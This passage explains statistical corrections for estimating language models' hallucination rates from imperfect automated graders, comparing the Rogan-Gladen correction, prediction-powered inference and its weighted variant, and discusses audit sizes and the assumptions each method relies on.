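### Each model needs its own error rates

In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, model A fabricates less than model B but draws more false alarms. Both have a miss rate of 20%. The correction puts them in the right order only if it uses each model's own *f*:

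| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10.88% | 6.68% |
| Model's own *f* | 8% | 2% |
| Corrected with its own *f* | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Corrected with a shared *f* of 5% | 7.8% | 2.2% |

With a shared *f*, the order stays wrong and the gap grows from 4.2 points to 5.6. Fiedler shows that with a shared *f* and *m*, the correction divides the observed gap by 1 − *f* − *m*. As long as *f* + *m* is below 1, this makes the gap larger but can't change its direction.

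In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's grades wrongly ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5, by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by 1 − *f* − *m*, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the uncertainty.

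Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes apply the same correction to several models. For example, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates for 11 models in 30 languages. They multiplied the share of tokens that a detector flagged by the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and divided by its recall (the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags). They used the same precision and recall for every model in a given language, so the correction could not change how the models ranked in that language.

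Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are, and ul Islam and colleagues measured it on passages into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. Suppose a detector has an *f* of 5% and an *m* of 20%. On a test set where 20% of statements are false, its precision and recall are both 80%, so multiplying an observed rate by precision and dividing by recall leaves it unchanged. A model with a true rate of 5% would have an observed rate of 8.75%, and the correction would not lower it. The researchers' results correlated strongly (0.83) with estimates based on human labels in five languages, but people had labelled the same kind of passages, so this comparison can't detect the problem.

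### A correction is only as precise as the audit

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives an example from an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

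The corrected rate can be negative. If an evaluation flags 4% of a model's statements and the audit estimates *f* at 5%, the numerator is −1%. The negative result may be due to chance, or the error rates may come from statements unlike the ones the evaluation scored. Reporting the rate as zero would hide this sign of a possible problem.

When there is no audit, the same paper suggests trying a range of plausible error rates and dropping any that could not have produced the observed rate. For model A, if *f* is between 5% and 10% and *m* is between 10% and 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.0%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about *f*. With *f* fixed at 10%, raising *m* from 10% to 30% moves the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.5%.

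### Correcting the average instead

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't estimate *f* and *m* separately. It starts with the average of the automatic verdicts on all the statements, counting each flag as 1 and each pass as 0. It then adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on a random audited sample:

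estimate = automatic rate on all statements + (human rate − automatic rate on the audited sample)

Suppose model A makes 10,000 statements, the automatic grader flags 10.88% of them as false, and people audit 500 at random. They find 20 false statements, a rate of 4.0%. The grader had flagged 16 of those and 38 true statements, a total of 54, or 10.8% of the sample. Its rate in the sample is therefore 6.8 points too high. Subtracting 6.8 points from its rate on all 10,000 statements, 10.88%, gives an estimate of about 4.1%.

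The margin of error depends mainly on how often the grader and the reviewers disagree. Here they disagree on 42 of the 500 statements, and the 95% margin is 2.5 points either way. The reviewers' verdicts alone give an estimate of 4.0% with a smaller margin, 1.7 points. Using the grader widens the margin because false statements are so rare that its 38 false alarms add more noise than its 10,000 verdicts remove.

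Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the automatic verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (automatic rate on all statements − automatic rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts agree:

λ = covariance of human and automatic verdicts ÷ [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of automatic verdicts]

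Here *n* is the number of audited statements and *N* the number with only an automatic verdict. In the example λ is about 0.27, so the grader gets roughly a quarter of its full weight. These are the results of all the methods on the same data:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 10.9% | ±0.6 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 4.1% | ±3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1% | ±2.5 |
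| Human verdicts alone | 4.0% | ±1.7 |
| Weighted version | 4.0% | ±1.5 |

The grader alone gives the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is the only one that is badly wrong. The weighted version does slightly better than the reviewers alone, by about as much as adding 120 human verdicts would. Apart from small errors in estimating the weight λ, it should never do worse than the reviewers alone, because setting λ to zero leaves only their verdicts.

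### How the corrections compare for model judges

Since late 2025, several papers have tested these corrections on language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The unweighted version is less precise, and Rogan and Gladen's correction is the least precise of the three.

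They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' responses. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and a random tenth of the human choices served as the audit. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The weighted version gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, and Rogan and Gladen's correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. The usual formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 human choices alone, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing.

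Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human verdicts alone. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, a grader with *f* and *m* of 5% helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. The correction is least useful for models that rarely hallucinate. If a model hallucinates 2% of the time, both error rates would have to be below 1.9%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

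In Fiedler's biology test, with Mistral Large as the judge, the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true gap of 4.8 points. The interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, narrowly excludes the true gap. With such a weak judge, the method relies mostly on the audited questions, and Gemma's lead on those was probably larger by chance.

### How many statements to audit

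Even with perfect reviewers, it takes a fairly large audit to separate a true rate of 4% from one of 6%. With 500 randomly sampled verdicts per model, the margin of error on the difference is 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs about 1,900 human verdicts per model. With the error rates of models A and B, the weighted method reduces this to about 1,200 if there are also 10,000 automatic verdicts per model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for this kind of calculation.

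Sampling flagged and unflagged statements separately can save more. For model A, reviewers could audit 250 of the 1,088 flagged statements and 250 of the 8,912 others. They would expect about 74 false statements in the first group and two in the second. The estimate weights each group by its share of all statements:

0.1088 × 74/250 + 0.8912 × 2/250 = 3.9%

The margin is about 1.2 points, roughly the same as for a random sample of 1,000 statements. This is approximate, because one more false statement in the unflagged group would raise the estimate by 0.36 points.

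These calculations treat statements as independent. If all 500 statements come from 25 long captions, they provide less information than one statement from each of 500 captions, because errors cluster within captions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. An evaluation of image descriptions could resample whole photographs.

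### When some claims stay unresolved

An audit assumes that reviewers can reach a verdict, but sometimes no available source settles a claim. Reviewers can still put lower and upper bounds on the hallucination rate. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, and reviewers find 80 supported and five refuted but can't settle the other 15. If the 85 verdicts are right, the rate for these claims is between 5%, if all 15 unsettled claims are true, and 20%, if all 15 are false.

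Dropping the unsupported claims would give 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. That figure is accurate only if unsupported claims are false as often as the rest, which is doubtful because invented details are hard to find in any source. Bounds can also be wide, from 1% to 32% for GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles, for example.

Investigating the unsupported claims narrows these bounds, but collecting more claims doesn't. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims in the same proportions, and reviewers search more widely for evidence on a random 100 of the 1,500 unsupported ones. If they settle all 100 and find 30 false, the estimated rate is 5% + 0.3 × 15%, or 9.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

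If two models' bounds don't overlap, the model with the higher bounds has the higher rate of false claims. A second model with 70 supported, 25 refuted and five unsupported claims has a rate between 25% and 30%, so it is worse than the first model on these claims, however many of the unsupported ones are true.

With 78 supported, 12 refuted and 10 unsupported claims, the second model's rate would be between 12% and 22%, which overlaps with the first model's 5% to 20%. We may still be able to tell which rate is higher if the models make some of the same claims. Suppose all ten of the second model's unsupported claims also appear among the first model's 15. Each shared claim is true for both models or false for both, so these ten add equally to both rates. Among the remaining claims, the first model has at most ten false ones and the second has at least 12, so the second model's rate is higher.

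### What the corrections assume

Prediction-powered inference requires the audited statements to be a random sample of the statements being scored. Suppose a developer instead builds an audit set of 250 true and 250 false statements to study the grader. At model A's error rates, the grader flags 20 of the true statements and 200 of the false ones. Human reviewers label 50% of the set false, while the grader flags 44%. The method therefore adds 6 points to the observed 10.88% and estimates 16.9%, when the true rate is 4%.

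Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's correction avoids this bias because it uses only the grader's error rates on true and on false statements. Those are still 8% and 20%, so the correction returns 4%. But it assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the audit set as on the model's other statements, an assumption that could fail if the developer picked unusually hard cases.

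Valjakka and colleagues describe their 900 labelled answers as a set for comparing graders, not for estimating how common hallucination is. They drew about equal numbers of questions from three datasets. The hallucination rate was 72% on one and about 30% on each of the others, so the overall rate depends on how many questions come from each dataset.

Researchers who reuse error rates on new statements must also assume that the rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies error rates measured on 164 pairs of items to 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. GPT-5.4 had wrongly labeled three of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. Even if that error rate is stable, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that lets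 a judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs. Researchers could use this version to treat short and long responses separately, but they would need to audit enough statements in each group.

Changing the grader changes the error rates too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of model judges on the same responses. The only single step that gave a robust improvement was from a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion. Moving to newer releases of the MiniMax judges did not. Developers who switch graders can reuse their human labels, but they have to run the new grader on the audited statements and recalculate the correction.

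All these methods also treat the human verdicts as correct. If reviewers overlook five of the 20 false statements in the audit of model A, the human rate falls from 4% to 3%, and a larger audit would only make the wrong figure more precise.

When the reference is incomplete, the source the reviewers check against matters most. Suppose that 30 of the 38 false alarms in that audit came from missing labels and the other eight from the grader. If the reviewers check the statements against the same labels instead of the photographs, they will mark those 30 true statements false, along with the 20 that are actually false. They will count 50 false statements where the grader counted 54, a difference of −0.8 points, and prediction-powered inference will return 10.1%, an estimate corrected for the grader's errors but not for the missing labels.
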